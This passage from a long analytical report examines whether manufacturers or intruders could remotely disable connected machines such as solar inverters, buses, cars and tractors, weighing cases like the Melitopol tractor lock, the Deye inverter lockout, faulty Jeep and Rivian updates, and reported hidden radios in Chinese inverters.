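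A more cautious estimate leaves out large plants. If these make up 35 percent of Huawei's capacity, as they do of Europe's total, the result is 114 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 26 GW. On a dull winter day with output at 10 percent, the same inverters would supply about 5 GW at noon. At night they would supply only battery power, if any.

The summer estimate of 26 GW is uncertain, because Huawei's mix of rooftop systems and large plants may differ from the European average and some of the inverters it shipped may never have been installed. But the estimate would have to be more than eight times too high for the true figure to be below 3 GW, which DNV treats as the European grid's reserve.

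Much smaller makers could reach that level too. If a maker can reach 70 percent of the capacity it has shipped and panels are at half output, it needs to have shipped only about 8.6 GW to switch off 3 GW. Eleven makers in DNV's data had shipped that much, and five of them are not Chinese. The number that could do this may be somewhat lower, since Spain's Power Electronics, one of the eleven, sells mainly to large plants. Concern about Chinese suppliers therefore covers only part of the problem. Hobhouse (2026) points out in *The Dragon in the Grid*, a brief for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, that European-made inverters also rely on internet connections and cloud servers.

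### Compared with a few hundred power stations

Replacing power stations with millions of small inverters spreads out the equipment but lets fewer organisations control it. Suppose 300 separate companies each run a 1 GW power station on a grid, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of breaking into each one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker would get into three stations on average, and the chance of getting into 26 would be practically zero. If the attacker had the same chance of breaking into Huawei, they would have a 1 percent chance of controlling 26 GW on a sunny day.

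This comparison is a little unfair to the inverter maker. A large company can afford better security than a small station operator, so it may be less likely to be hacked. Separate companies also share weaknesses. In May 2023, attackers targeted 22 Danish energy companies, starting with a flaw in one brand of firewall, although DNV reports that a quick response prevented widespread disruption. Assuming that break-ins at power stations are independent therefore understates the chance of many being hacked at once.

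The difference is larger when no hacking is needed. A government might need to compel only one maker to switch off 26 GW of inverters. To switch off 26 GW of power stations, it would have to compel 26 companies, some perhaps in other countries, and hope that none refused or warned anyone.

SolarPower Europe argues that small solar systems make Europe less dependent on single large targets. This is true of physical attacks and ordinary breakdowns. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. To do comparable damage to rooftop solar, attackers would have to visit a huge number of houses. If one home inverter breaks down, the grid loses only a few kilowatts.

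Power stations also have staff on duty who can question a strange command or take over by hand, whereas nobody watches a home inverter. If the maker's server switched it off, the owner might find out only from an app that gets its information from the same server.

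## When have makers or dealers stopped machines from afar, on purpose or by mistake?

Nobody is publicly known to have switched off anything close to 26 GW of inverters. The most famous deliberate case involved at most 27 farm machines. The largest known cases were mistakes, such as the update Jeep sent to about 26,000 of its cars in 2025.

### The Melitopol tractors

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the next weeks, soldiers took all 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from the city's John Deere dealership, Agrotek, according to Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report of 1 May, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder. Rival groups came at different times of day, and one truck used to haul the machines away had a white "Z" painted on it and appeared to be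 military.

The thieves took some of the machines only to a nearby village. They took others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia, and satellite positioning tracked these to the village of Zakhan Yurt. CNN's contact said the thieves found there that they couldn't turn the harvesters on, because someone had locked them remotely. The machines then sat on a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The contact believed the thieves had found consultants in Russia to get around the lock, and said the harvesters would bring in some money as spare parts anyway.

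Nearly all of this comes from one person, whom CNN described as a Ukrainian businessman in the area who knew the details of the case. CNN had good reason to withhold the name, for the contact's safety, but readers can't judge how the contact knew. Someone close to the dealership could have seen the machines' positions on a screen. It would be harder for someone in Melitopol to learn what happened when the thieves tried to start the engines, unless the machines sent that information over their data link or someone in Chechnya passed it on.

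Dozens of retellings can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Modern Farmer's *Russian Troops Reportedly Loot $5 Million of Farm Equipment* (2022) and Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* both took the story from CNN. The Modern Farmer article welcomed the lock as, at last, an ethical use of Deere's security system. Farmers Weekly also showed a video of farm machines on lorries, but the Ukrainian caption places that theft in the Donetsk region, and some of the combines were made by Claas, not Deere. The video supports the general claim that Russian forces were taking farm machinery, but not the claim that any of it was remotely locked.

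It is also unclear how many machines were locked. CNN opened its report by saying that the thieves couldn't use any of the equipment, but the contact was quoted only about the harvesters that reached Chechnya. It is not known whether the machines in the nearby village would start.

No one seems to know who locked the machines, either. The Drive (2022) noted that none of the reports named the sender of the command. It asked John Deere for details but had received no answer when it published. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, and The Washington Times (2022) credited the dealership, while Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credited the owners. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), an article from the security magazine CSO, first credited "unidentified Ukrainians" and later named the dealership. Farm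 Equipment, The Washington Times and Telishevska all cite CNN or its contact, but CNN didn't say who did it.

A dealer could plausibly have locked the stolen machines remotely, since John Deere lets dealers push updates through JDLink. But the driver normally has to approve updates, and a thief would have little reason to. If the contact was right, the lock was therefore more likely a command or a changed setting than new firmware. The CSO article attributes it to "VIN-locking", which lets only authorised technicians with special codes work on a machine's internal network. This would help explain why the thieves could not easily undo the lock, but not how someone applied it remotely.

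In the same article, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that the tool Deere had used was potentially available to moderately skilled hackers. He assumed that Deere had sent the locking command, which nobody had established.

The CSO article of 27 May describes the machines' situation only as of 1 May, and what happened to them afterwards is unclear. The thieves had some chance of reviving them, because American farmers were already buying cracked Ukrainian copies of Deere's diagnostic programs to do their own repairs. Somebody with such a program, a cable and several months may well get past a lock that would stop a thief on the first night. It is reasonable to believe that some harvesters wouldn't start in Chechnya in spring 2022, but it is not known whether any of them were running by the autumn harvest.

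### Deye's inverters, November 2024

The Deye case is better documented, mainly because the maker admitted that its inverters contain the mechanism in question. The inverters Deye builds for Sol-Ark are hybrids, which manage both solar panels and a battery. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an article on the German technology blog BornCity, reports that Sol-Ark had held the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other companies sold Deye-branded inverters there anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court to defend its rights.

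Around 15 November 2024, owners found that their Deye-branded inverters had stopped. The screen displayed a message that the inverter was not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or the United Kingdom, with a contact for each country. Both companies sent statements to the German news site heise online, which published them in its *Photovoltaics*. The table shows these statements beside owners' reports to blogs and forums.

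| | Owners | Sol-Ark | Deye |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Inverters stopped and showed a message | Deye-branded inverters showed a message that wrongly suggested Sol-Ark could service them | "A few inverters" showed a pop-up message |
| Where | United States, Puerto Rico, Canada, Panama and Costa Rica | United States and Puerto Rico | United States only |
| Cause | Many suspected a shutdown signal from Deye | Unauthorised sales, followed by actions of Deye's that Sol-Ark does not control | An automatic authorisation check in the inverter, with no human action |
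| Way out | One owner received an unlocking code from Deye | A discount on equivalent inverters until 31 December | Contact the seller or Deye |

Deye said that it had not remotely controlled or affected the inverters "in any way", and that they regularly check their own authorisation. This denial is narrower than it sounds, because an automatic check can still lock an inverter. Deye determines whether the inverter passes, either through its server's response or, if the check takes place entirely inside the inverter, through the rule it wrote.

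The timing is also hard to explain by a purely internal check. Inverters bought at different times would be unlikely to all fail in the same week unless the code contained a date or a recent update had added the check. The BornCity blogger took Sol-Ark's statement to mean that inverters without an internet connection kept working. That would point to Deye's server, but it is an interpretation and not a test result. A reader of the blog suggested that Deye had picked the inverters using serial numbers and sales lists, but this is an unconfirmed assumption, as the reader acknowledged.

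The reason for the lock is also disputed. Deye said that its inverters lacked UL certification, an American safety approval, and could be dangerous if people used them in breach of the rules. Certification may well have been a concern, but it cannot fully explain the lock if the reports from other countries are true. Two competitors, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), said on 19 November that the messages on the screens had referred to exclusivity agreements. That suggests a commercial dispute, although competitors had an interest in presenting it that way. They also promised never to put unauthorised disabling code in their own products, but customers have no practical way to check this.

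The most serious account comes from a comment under the BornCity article. A German with a property in Costa Rica wrote that a European version of the inverter had shut down there, leaving the house without power, water or a working toilet for sixteen days until Deye supplied a code. The owner reported then finding different firmware on the inverter and needing Deye's help again to install the newest version. Nobody has verified this. If it is accurate, the lock disabled an inverter far outside the market it was meant for, and Deye's statement that only American inverters were affected is wrong. A simple pop-up would also not easily explain the different firmware, though the owner may have been mistaken about which version was there before.

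Some early claims overstated what Deye did and could do. BornCity's headline says that Deye switched off inverters in Britain and Pakistan, but the article cites no owner in either country, only a message that names the two countries. The article also concludes that Deye can bypass Sol-Ark's own platform, but according to the article's own correction, no Sol-Ark-branded inverter was affected and there is no indication that Deye can shut one down. Sol-Ark itself probably could, if the inverter is online.

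It is fairly well established that some Deye-branded inverters in the United States stopped in mid-November 2024 because they failed a check that Deye had built into them. Their number is unknown, and the only count from anyone in a position to know is Deye's "a few". It is also unknown whether an employee did something that week to make the check fail, though this makes little difference to an owner without electricity.

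Lenders disable machines more routinely. In August 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the car-loan company USASF Servicing, accusing it of wrongly disabling borrowers' cars thousands of times, including when the borrowers were not in default. The lender, rather than the carmaker, controlled the locks, using devices fitted to the cars it financed. Such locks stop one car at a time, but the complaint suggests that an operator who uses them routinely can make many mistakes.

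### Jeep, October 2025

Faulty updates show what happens when one release damages many machines. They are also better documented than deliberate locks, because carmakers have to report safety defects to regulators.

On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an update to its Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. Owners installed it by accepting a pop-up message. Mopar Insiders' *Jeep® Wrangler 4xe Over-The-Air (OTA) Update Leaves Owners Stranded* reports that the cars often ran normally at first, then lost power while moving, sometimes at highway speed. A Jeep representative on an owners' forum told people who had installed the update to avoid the hybrid and electric modes, and everyone else to ignore the pop-up.

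Jeep cancelled the update and, on Saturday evening, began sending out a fix that restored the previous software. The halt therefore came within roughly a day of the Friday release, though the exact hour isn't public. Bell, in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, notes that the Friday release probably made things worse, because the failures began outside working hours and some dealers didn't know the cause.

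Jeep's parent company told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that its update records showed 24,238 vehicles had received the software (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710*, 2025). The Car Guide's *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) lists another 1,707 in Canada.

These figures count cars that could lose power, not cars that stopped. The recall report gives the share with the defect as 100 percent because all of them had the faulty software. By 15 October, the company knew of 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records. The American regulator had more than 200 complaints, and the Canadian one had seven. Even if each of these roughly 440 reports concerned a different car, they would cover less than 2 percent of the cars with the update. The true share was probably higher, because many owners would not have complained within five days, but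 nobody has published it. The company knew of no accidents or injuries.

The fault is more worrying than the count. The update was for the telematics unit, but incomplete communication between that unit and the processor controlling the hybrid drive could make the processor restart, cutting the car's power without warning. This could happen without any change to the drive's own software. Yutong's assurance that its update system has no physical connection to propulsion would mean little in a vehicle designed like this one.

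Mopar Insiders blames an incomplete software package. The recall report leaves the space for the cause blank.

Jeep's faulty update had needed the owner's approval, but the fix installed itself once the car had been switched on for about ten minutes with good mobile coverage. Skipping approval was sensible in an emergency, since a pop-up would have left some drivers with dangerous software. It also means that Jeep had chosen to ask for approval of the earlier update, as the car did not prevent Jeep from installing software without it.

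The problem wasn't entirely over by Sunday. A remote fix could end the immediate danger within days, but finding the exact cause took longer. The recall report describes the interim measure as a change to the "backend policy" and says the final remedy was still under development. FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), a notice of 23 October, told dealers to stop selling the affected cars, and the accompanying letter told owners that no remedy was available yet. The company planned to start notifying owners on 25 November, more than six weeks after the update.

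### Rivian, November 2023

Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks, had a similar accident with a milder result. On 13 November 2023, it sent out an update containing the wrong build with the wrong security certificates, which an employee called a "fat finger" error, according to InsideEVs. The installation froze, and the vehicles' central screens went blank.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Rivian said it identified the problem within two hours and immediately cancelled the update. By then, 1,463 vehicles had installed it. Rivian's software chief, Wassym Bensaid, told Electrek that this was around 3 percent of the company's consumer vehicles, which implies a fleet of about 49,000.

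If installations had continued at the same pace for a full day instead of two hours, about 17,500 vehicles would have had the faulty software, over a third of the fleet. The real number would probably have been lower, because the keenest owners install updates first. Rivian's owners also had to start the installation themselves, which slowed its spread much as a staged rollout would have.

The trucks could still drive, though some information also disappeared from the display behind the steering wheel. Rivian told Green Car Reports that it keeps safety-critical systems separate from the rest. This separation is the main difference from the Jeep case. Both companies sent bad software to a part that drivers don't associate with driving, but the fault affected driving only in the Jeep.

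Rivian at first warned that the trucks would need a "physical repair". 404 Media reported the warning, then corrected its headline when this turned out to be unnecessary. After about 36 hours of work, Rivian had a fix it could send over the air, which it released that Wednesday. So even the maker was unsure for a day whether it could still reach the broken part remotely.

### Repair through the same link

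These accidents leave little doubt that a carmaker can change thousands of vehicles within hours. It is less clear how far this applies to farm machinery. John Fulton, an agricultural engineer at Ohio State University, argued in *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* that anyone wanting to do serious damage would have to hack a big manufacturer, and even then would have to attack one farm at a time. Deere's dealers do choose updates for one tractor at a time, but this may only reflect how dealers work. The Melitopol case is too small to show whether Deere could send one command to its whole fleet.

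It is much harder to judge how long a fleet would stay down, and these cases are not enough to settle it. Jeep and Rivian could repair their cars remotely because the faulty software left enough of the data link working, and because both companies badly wanted the cars back on the road. Remote repair can also work for larger numbers of cars. General Motors used it for a software fault that could cause brake failure in almost 70,000 electric cars, according to TechRadar's *General Motors issues recall for almost 70,000 EVs from Chevrolet and Cadillac*.

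A hostile operator would not send such a repair, and could write firmware that refuses any further update. Someone would then have to visit every machine with a cable and clean software, which often only the maker can supply. Owners might also argue with the maker over the cost, as they sometimes do after ordinary updates. Carscoops (2026) reports that one Volkswagen owner blames such an update for a $1,600 repair bill.

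Office computers offer a better guide to this kind of failure than any car or inverter so far. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers did not stay on long enough to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike did all it could to help, and technicians could get to the computers, which were in offices and airports. Rooftop inverters and tractors in the middle of a harvest would take longer to reach.

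## What have inspections of imported inverters, buses and cars found?

Owners of Deye inverters learned about the lock only when it stopped their machines. Inspectors try to find such features before anyone uses them. They take a machine apart, read its software or watch what it transmits. Their findings have added to a long argument about Chinese equipment, in which people often confuse four claims. The table lists these claims from easiest to hardest to prove.

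| Claim | What would establish it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documented link: the machine has a remote connection that the maker acknowledges | A manual, a contract or the maker's own statement | How much the maker could do through it |
| Undocumented part: the machine contains communication equipment that its documents don't list | A teardown, compared with the parts list | Whether the part works, and why it is there |
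| Bypass: the part could carry commands past the owner's firewall | A test in which the part connects to an outside network and changes what the machine does | Who would use it |
| Intent: someone fitted the part, or keeps the link, in order to do harm | Orders, records of misuse, or code with no innocent use | Whether they would go through with it |

A maker with bad intentions could misuse its documented link to a device and wouldn't need a hidden part. An undocumented radio matters mainly at large solar plants, where the operator has blocked the maker's usual connection. It would add little to a home inverter that is already constantly connected to its maker's cloud.

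### The Reuters report of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found "rogue" communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. The experts, who take apart grid equipment to check it for security problems, found devices that were not listed in the product documents. One source said that undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

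These claims came from two people who withheld their names because they had no permission to speak to the press. They would not identify the makers or say how many devices they knew of. Reuters couldn't find out how many inverters and batteries the experts had opened, so the share that contained the devices is unknown.

The sources said the experts had found undocumented devices that could let someone get around firewalls remotely, and one source called them a built-in way to "physically destroy the grid". The article describes no test in which a device connected to anything. Mike Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, told Reuters that China sees value in putting some American infrastructure at risk. His remark is about China's motives in general and doesn't help establish what the devices were for.

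Two days later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more detail and credible named sources. Some of his readers suggested innocent explanations. One pointed out that governments had asked for grid equipment that can communicate, and that manufacturers save money by building many products around one chip with several kinds of radio. Another noted that a cellular radio in the United States has to use an American mobile network, whose operator could see its connections. Nobody seems to have published records of such connections.

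The solar industry's replies added no facts about the devices. The trade publication pv magazine said in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the story. ESMC, whose members compete with Chinese makers, called the report "very concerning" and urged the European Commission to develop a "toolbox" for inverter security. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of smearing China's achievements.

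The US Department of Energy told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to disclose and document what their products can do, and that undisclosed functions "may not have malicious intent". Its statement neither confirmed nor denied the discovery, but suggested that officials already knew of equipment that did not match its documentation.

### The Danish circuit boards

A week after the Reuters story, the Danish newspaper Berlingske reported that a routine inspection had found unexplained components on imported circuit boards meant for the country's energy supply. Green Power Denmark, the trade association that disclosed the finding, told pv magazine that the boards had nothing to do with solar inverters, although many people connected the two stories. The association would not say what equipment the boards were for, because the investigation was still under way.

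The association's chief technology officer, Jørgen S. Christensen, said he did not know how serious the finding was or whether anyone had meant harm, but that the components should not have been there. The boards were designed for several uses, so an innocent explanation is fairly plausible, since a supplier may fit the same parts to every board and leave some unused. Green Power Denmark was asking the suppliers why the parts were there, and no answer seems to be public.

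The Danish finding is another undocumented part, reported by a named organisation but not described. The finding also influenced the debate about solar power. Walburga Hemetsberger, head of SolarPower Europe, told pv magazine that the discovery was "highly concerning" and showed the need for stronger cybersecurity rules for solar equipment, though she noted that the suspicious parts were not solar components.

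### What US agencies found and repeated

On 20 August 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration sent a four-page note about solar-powered road equipment, such as signs, traffic cameras and weather stations. According to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), the note said that undocumented cellular radios had been found "in certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and battery management systems. The note did not name a country of origin.

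The note may not independently confirm the Reuters article of May, because the transport department told Reuters that the note "summarises public and unclassified reporting", which may include that article. The note also goes further than the article, which mentioned cellular radios only in batteries. It may draw on other reports, since it cites federal and state-level sources, or it may merge two claims.

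The best evidence so far is an Energy Department analysis dated 20 January 2026, which the department gave to some energy companies but did not publish. Its national laboratories examined about 30 inverters and found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions, Nichola Groom reported for Reuters. In two of the inverters, communications differed from the official documentation, but the laboratories judged both differences unintentional and harmless.

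pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) gives the likely reason for such differences. The documents supplied with an inverter often list only the communication features that the maker has activated. If a chip can also use Bluetooth, for instance, and the maker has left Bluetooth off, the papers may not mention it. The department advised owners to check for themselves which features their inverters have and disable those they don't need.

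The analysis is consistent with the main factual claim of the Reuters story. Two of the 30 inverters, about 7 percent, had communications that didn't match their documents, so such mismatches may be fairly common. The analysis provides no evidence for the more alarming reading, that somebody planted the devices.

It doesn't rule that reading out, either. If one inverter in ten contained a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). If one in a hundred did, the sample would miss them all 74 percent of the time. The laboratories may not have chosen their inverters at random, and it isn't clear whether they looked at the machines Reuters' sources were describing. The reported results also cover only inverters, so they don't resolve the claim about radios in batteries.

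Nine days after the date on that analysis, the US Federal Railroad Administration repeated the original warning. Its *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) told railways that their inverters and batteries could contain unexplained communication devices. The alert cited the Reuters story, which it described as "corroborated" by a November 2024 Energy Department report on batteries, but did not mention the newer analysis. The Energy Department report might describe the same discoveries that Reuters' sources knew about, so it may not be a separate finding.

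An expert quoted by Energy-Storage.news similarly claimed that there were documented cases of backdoors or hidden communication equipment in Chinese inverters. The remark includes no maker, model or part, so outsiders can't check it.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a photograph, part number or firmware analysis of a hidden radio in a Chinese inverter. There is also no proof of intent. DW reports that there is no known case of Chinese inverters being used to shut down part of a European grid.

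### Ruter's buses in the mountain

More is known about the Norwegian bus test, because Ruter named the buses and described the connection it found. Nordiskbil, drawing on the newspaper Aftenposten, reported that the company quietly took two electric buses to Drammen, a town near Oslo, in summer 2025. One was a new Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The testers drove them in a mine to block outside signals.

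The Yutong could receive over-the-air updates, unlike the VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says the Yutong's connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The card may be Romanian simply because Yutong buys all its SIM cards for Europe in one country.

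The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send out pictures of passengers. Only one route led from outside to the bus's critical functions, which makes the bus easy to isolate, and Ruter began adding its own safeguards. The experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has fixed them, but before that, others besides Yutong might have been able to misuse the link.

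News coverage tended to leave out the words "in theory". The Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) opened by saying that the test had shown the maker could turn the buses off. Ruter found a connection through which this seemed possible, but it did not report an actual shutdown. According to EVMagz, Ruter later stressed that the risk was theoretical and that it knew of no incidents. A realistic shutdown test would need Yutong's server access or signing key, so Ruter could hardly have run one alone.

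Yutong's denial is hard to reconcile with Ruter's conclusion. The company calls remote intervention technically impossible, yet acknowledges that the buses have some remote functions, such as heating or cooling the interior before service, which it says only the local operators can use. It told The Guardian that its data is encrypted, stored in Germany and used only for maintaining and improving its vehicles. These assurances address spying, but not whether Yutong could stop a bus remotely. An independent test could probably settle the dispute by having Yutong try to stop one of its buses using all its own credentials.

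Movia, which runs public transport around Copenhagen, described the Norwegian work in more reassuring terms than Ruter did. It told the Associated Press that Norwegian advisers had shown at a conference that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Both accounts could be true if "control" means steering or driving the bus rather than stopping it.

The test provides little evidence on whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. It compared a new Chinese bus with an older European one, so the difference might come from the year of manufacture as much as the country. A new European bus with over-the-air updates might have had a similar connection. Ruter described the problem as one for connected buses in general. So far, it has documented a connection and, in unusual detail, where that connection leads.

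### Denmark's review on paper

Movia had reason to take the Norwegian result seriously. In November 2025, Yutong had made 262 of the 613 electric buses that Movia needed for its weekday service, or 43 percent, according to the City of Copenhagen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). Chinese makers had built 420 in all. That count excludes 49 buses from Ebusco, which is mainly European-owned but has its buses assembled in China from mostly Chinese parts.

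Denmark's civil protection agency told Movia in September 2025 that it knew of no case in which anyone had remotely disabled an electric bus, and that flaws can occur in any component, whoever makes it. But it advised Movia to consider whether one compromised part, shared by many buses, could allow an attack on the whole fleet, and to take account of laws in the maker's country, such as China's 2017 intelligence law.

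In September 2026, Movia published a review by the consultancy EY. The review found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, and it gave Yutong 100 percent for software updates, EconoTimes reports. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test the buses. Such a review can show whether a maker has the right procedures on paper, but it cannot detect undocumented parts and reveals little about what Yutong could do if ordered to misuse a documented link.

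Movia also had a financial reason to welcome the result, because it had estimated that choosing European buses in future contracts would cost an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year. EY may still be right, and its finding fits Ruter's view that the problem is not specifically Chinese, but the finding is weak evidence that the problem is small.

### The BYD Shark 6

In September 2026, the Australian investigative television programme Four Corners showed a security researcher interfering with a Shark 6, a plug-in hybrid pickup from the Chinese carmaker BYD. He listened through the cabin microphones and controlled the door locks and audio. While the car was being driven at night, he switched off its headlights and started its wipers.

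In its work on the BYD Shark 6, Fortify Labs set out to simulate the remote access that a carmaker already has and to show how someone could abuse it. Its *BYD Shark 6* (2026) says that the work was never about how an outsider would get in. Paganini (2026), in *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars*, nevertheless described the car as "remotely hacked", which suggests that a stranger could do the same from anywhere.

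The researchers needed physical access to install their software on the car's head unit, the computer behind the central screen, but could then control it remotely. They first replaced BYD's SIM card with their own mobile connection, so the test did not involve BYD's servers. To control the headlights and wipers, they also had to wire a small computer into the car's internal network to imitate a compromised controller.

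The researchers also credited BYD with good design in the head unit, where barriers kept their software away from more sensitive parts, such as the cameras. They did not try to break through those barriers, and they changed no firmware. They said that their method of entry also works on some other makers' cars, and they withheld it because stalkers and domestic abusers could use it.

BYD reproduced the flaw in the head unit and promised an over-the-air update to fix it. According to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring*, the company objected that an app can use the microphone or location only after someone in the car accepts a prompt. It also said that the attack on the lights and wipers required tapping the wiring of that particular car. *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims* (Zurvas, 2026), a sympathetic account by a car blogger, adds that BYD is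 assessing whether the internal network needs extra checks on its messages.

These are good answers to the fear that a stranger could hack the car remotely, but they have little bearing on BYD's own access, which was the subject of the simulation. A permission prompt limits what an app can do, but the company that writes the head unit's software could remove the prompt in an update. BYD can also install software on a car remotely.

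The simulation did not test, however, whether anyone could reach the lights from the head unit or through an update, because Fortify Labs wired a computer directly into the internal network. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars*, reports that in a later, separate academic study, four researchers interfered with driver-assistance functions in other models from two Chinese brands after compromising only the head unit. That makes the danger in the simulation more believable, but it does not show that the Shark 6 has the same weakness.

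Neither study found a hidden part or any sign that BYD means to misuse its access. Fortify Labs said the same risk applies to carmakers from the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, but political attention has stayed on China. In November, fourteen members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to assess whether BYD cars are a security threat, according to Gasgoo's *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks* (2026).

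### What a teardown can miss

In a teardown, inspectors identify the chips on each circuit board and look for antennas and SIM cards. If the firmware isn't encrypted, they can copy it and study what it does. They can also scan for radio signals, as the US highway advisory recommended, though a scan will miss a radio that doesn't transmit until someone activates it.

Software is the larger problem. Suppose a laboratory examines an inverter in March and finds nothing wrong with version 4.1 of its firmware. In April, the maker releases version 4.2. The inverter accepts it because the signature is valid, but the laboratory has never examined it. The new version could switch on an unused radio that was harmless in March. To keep its result current, the laboratory would have to examine every release, and a maker that updates each of its 20 models four times a year would send it 80 files.

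Even that might not be enough, because a manufacturer's server can send different software to different machines. The laboratory's inverter could receive a clean update while inverters in a particular country receive a malicious one. Inspectors would need to compare the hash of the firmware they studied with the hash of the firmware customers are running.

Fortify Labs sees the same difficulty in proposals for a cybersecurity star rating for cars. A crash-test rating stays useful because the car's structure and the physics of a collision don't change after the sale, but a car that earned five stars for cybersecurity could turn out to be vulnerable the next day. The problem is worse for long-lived fleets. Some of Movia's bus contracts could run until 2041, and Movia can't demand new buses partway through.

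Intent is even harder to find by inspection. A stop command has legitimate uses, such as protecting electricians working on a solar system, and the code looks the same whatever the sender's reasons. Inspectors might find a hidden date or a list of target countries, as Deye's on-screen message suggests its inverters had, but a hostile maker could leave them out until it needed them.

Inspections give more lasting answers about hardware than about software, because an update can't add a modem to an inverter that doesn't have one. If a teardown shows that a large plant's inverters contain no radio, and the only cable to the outside passes through a firewall the operator controls, that finding will hold until someone replaces a part.

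## Have outsiders taken over these channels?

Outsiders have got into the systems of several manufacturers. A few of them, all researchers, could have sent commands to millions of machines, but they reported the flaws so that the manufacturers could fix them. The criminals and saboteurs who have stopped or damaged machines reached far fewer machines, often by using a stolen or factory-set password.

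### Tests on solar platforms

In 2024, researchers at the security company Bitdefender examined a Deye inverter and its Solarman data logger. According to Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second*, they found a way into every account on Solarman's platform, which many brands share. Owners use an ordinary account to see how much power their panels produce, but an installer's account can also control devices and change their voltage and frequency settings. Solarman and Deye have since fixed the flaws.

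The platform managed about 195 GW of solar capacity in more than two million installations. That figure seems to be Solarman's own, not one the researchers measured. It is at most 14 percent of the world's solar capacity, which was more than 1,400 GW at the start of 2024, and less than half of the 400-plus GW that the United States uses on average. Bitdefender overstated both comparisons when it called the capacity a fifth of the world's solar output and enough to power the entire United States.

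The installations were also spread across about 190 countries, so no single grid could have lost all 195 GW. But if a tenth of the capacity was on the European grid and running at half output, an intruder could have cut almost 10 GW of generation, about three times the reserve that DNV assumes for Europe.

In December of the same year, Claims Journal's *Hacking Rooftop Solar Is a Way to Break Europe's Power Grid* (2024) reported that Vangelis Stykas, co-founder of the security firm Atropos.ai, said he had gained enough access to the controls of solar devices to turn them off. Switching off other people's devices to prove this would be unethical, so the claim depends on Stykas's judgement of what the controls would have done.

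In March 2025 the security company Forescout (2025) published a broader study of products from six of the ten largest solar vendors. It found 46 new flaws, all in equipment or services from Sungrow, Growatt and the German maker SMA. It reported no new flaws at Huawei, GoodWe or Ginlong Solis, which is only weak evidence that their products are safer. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaws in Solar Inverters* (2025) reports that attackers could have used the flaws to take over owners' accounts, run commands on a vendor's cloud or gain a foothold in its internal systems. The last of these is the most worrying, because an intruder might eventually reach the servers that build and sign firmware. The three companies have fixed the flaws.

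Forescout also categorized 93 solar power security flaws that others had already published. Of these, 38 percent were in monitoring devices and 25 percent in cloud services, while only 15 percent affected inverters directly. Bitdefender likewise found a way to reach inverters through a website.

Forescout concluded that attackers could have taken control of entire fleets and switched them off and on together. It was more careful about the effect on the grid, writing in its full report, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that "we can hypothesize" that such an attacker could cause instability. Forescout sells products that detect attacks on solar equipment, so it has some commercial interest in the claim about the grid.

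The strongest solar result of 2026 is a set of flaws in inverters from the European companies Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer, described on Reversemode (2026), the website of the security researcher Ruben Santamarta. The flaws affect tens of thousands of inverters with a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts. That is roughly a megawatt per inverter, over a hundred times the capacity of a typical home inverter, so most of them must be in large solar plants.

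A flaw in the inverter itself weakens the protection large plants get from blocking the manufacturer's access. An attacker might still have to get past the plant's firewall first, but in one campaign in Poland, attackers breached the firewalls of at least 30 energy sites.

Charalambos Konstantinou, who studies attacks on inverters at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, told pv magazine that many people who had found flaws in inverters could not reach the manufacturer to report them. The published cases therefore probably leave out some flaws that have not been fixed.

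### Tests on cars and tractors

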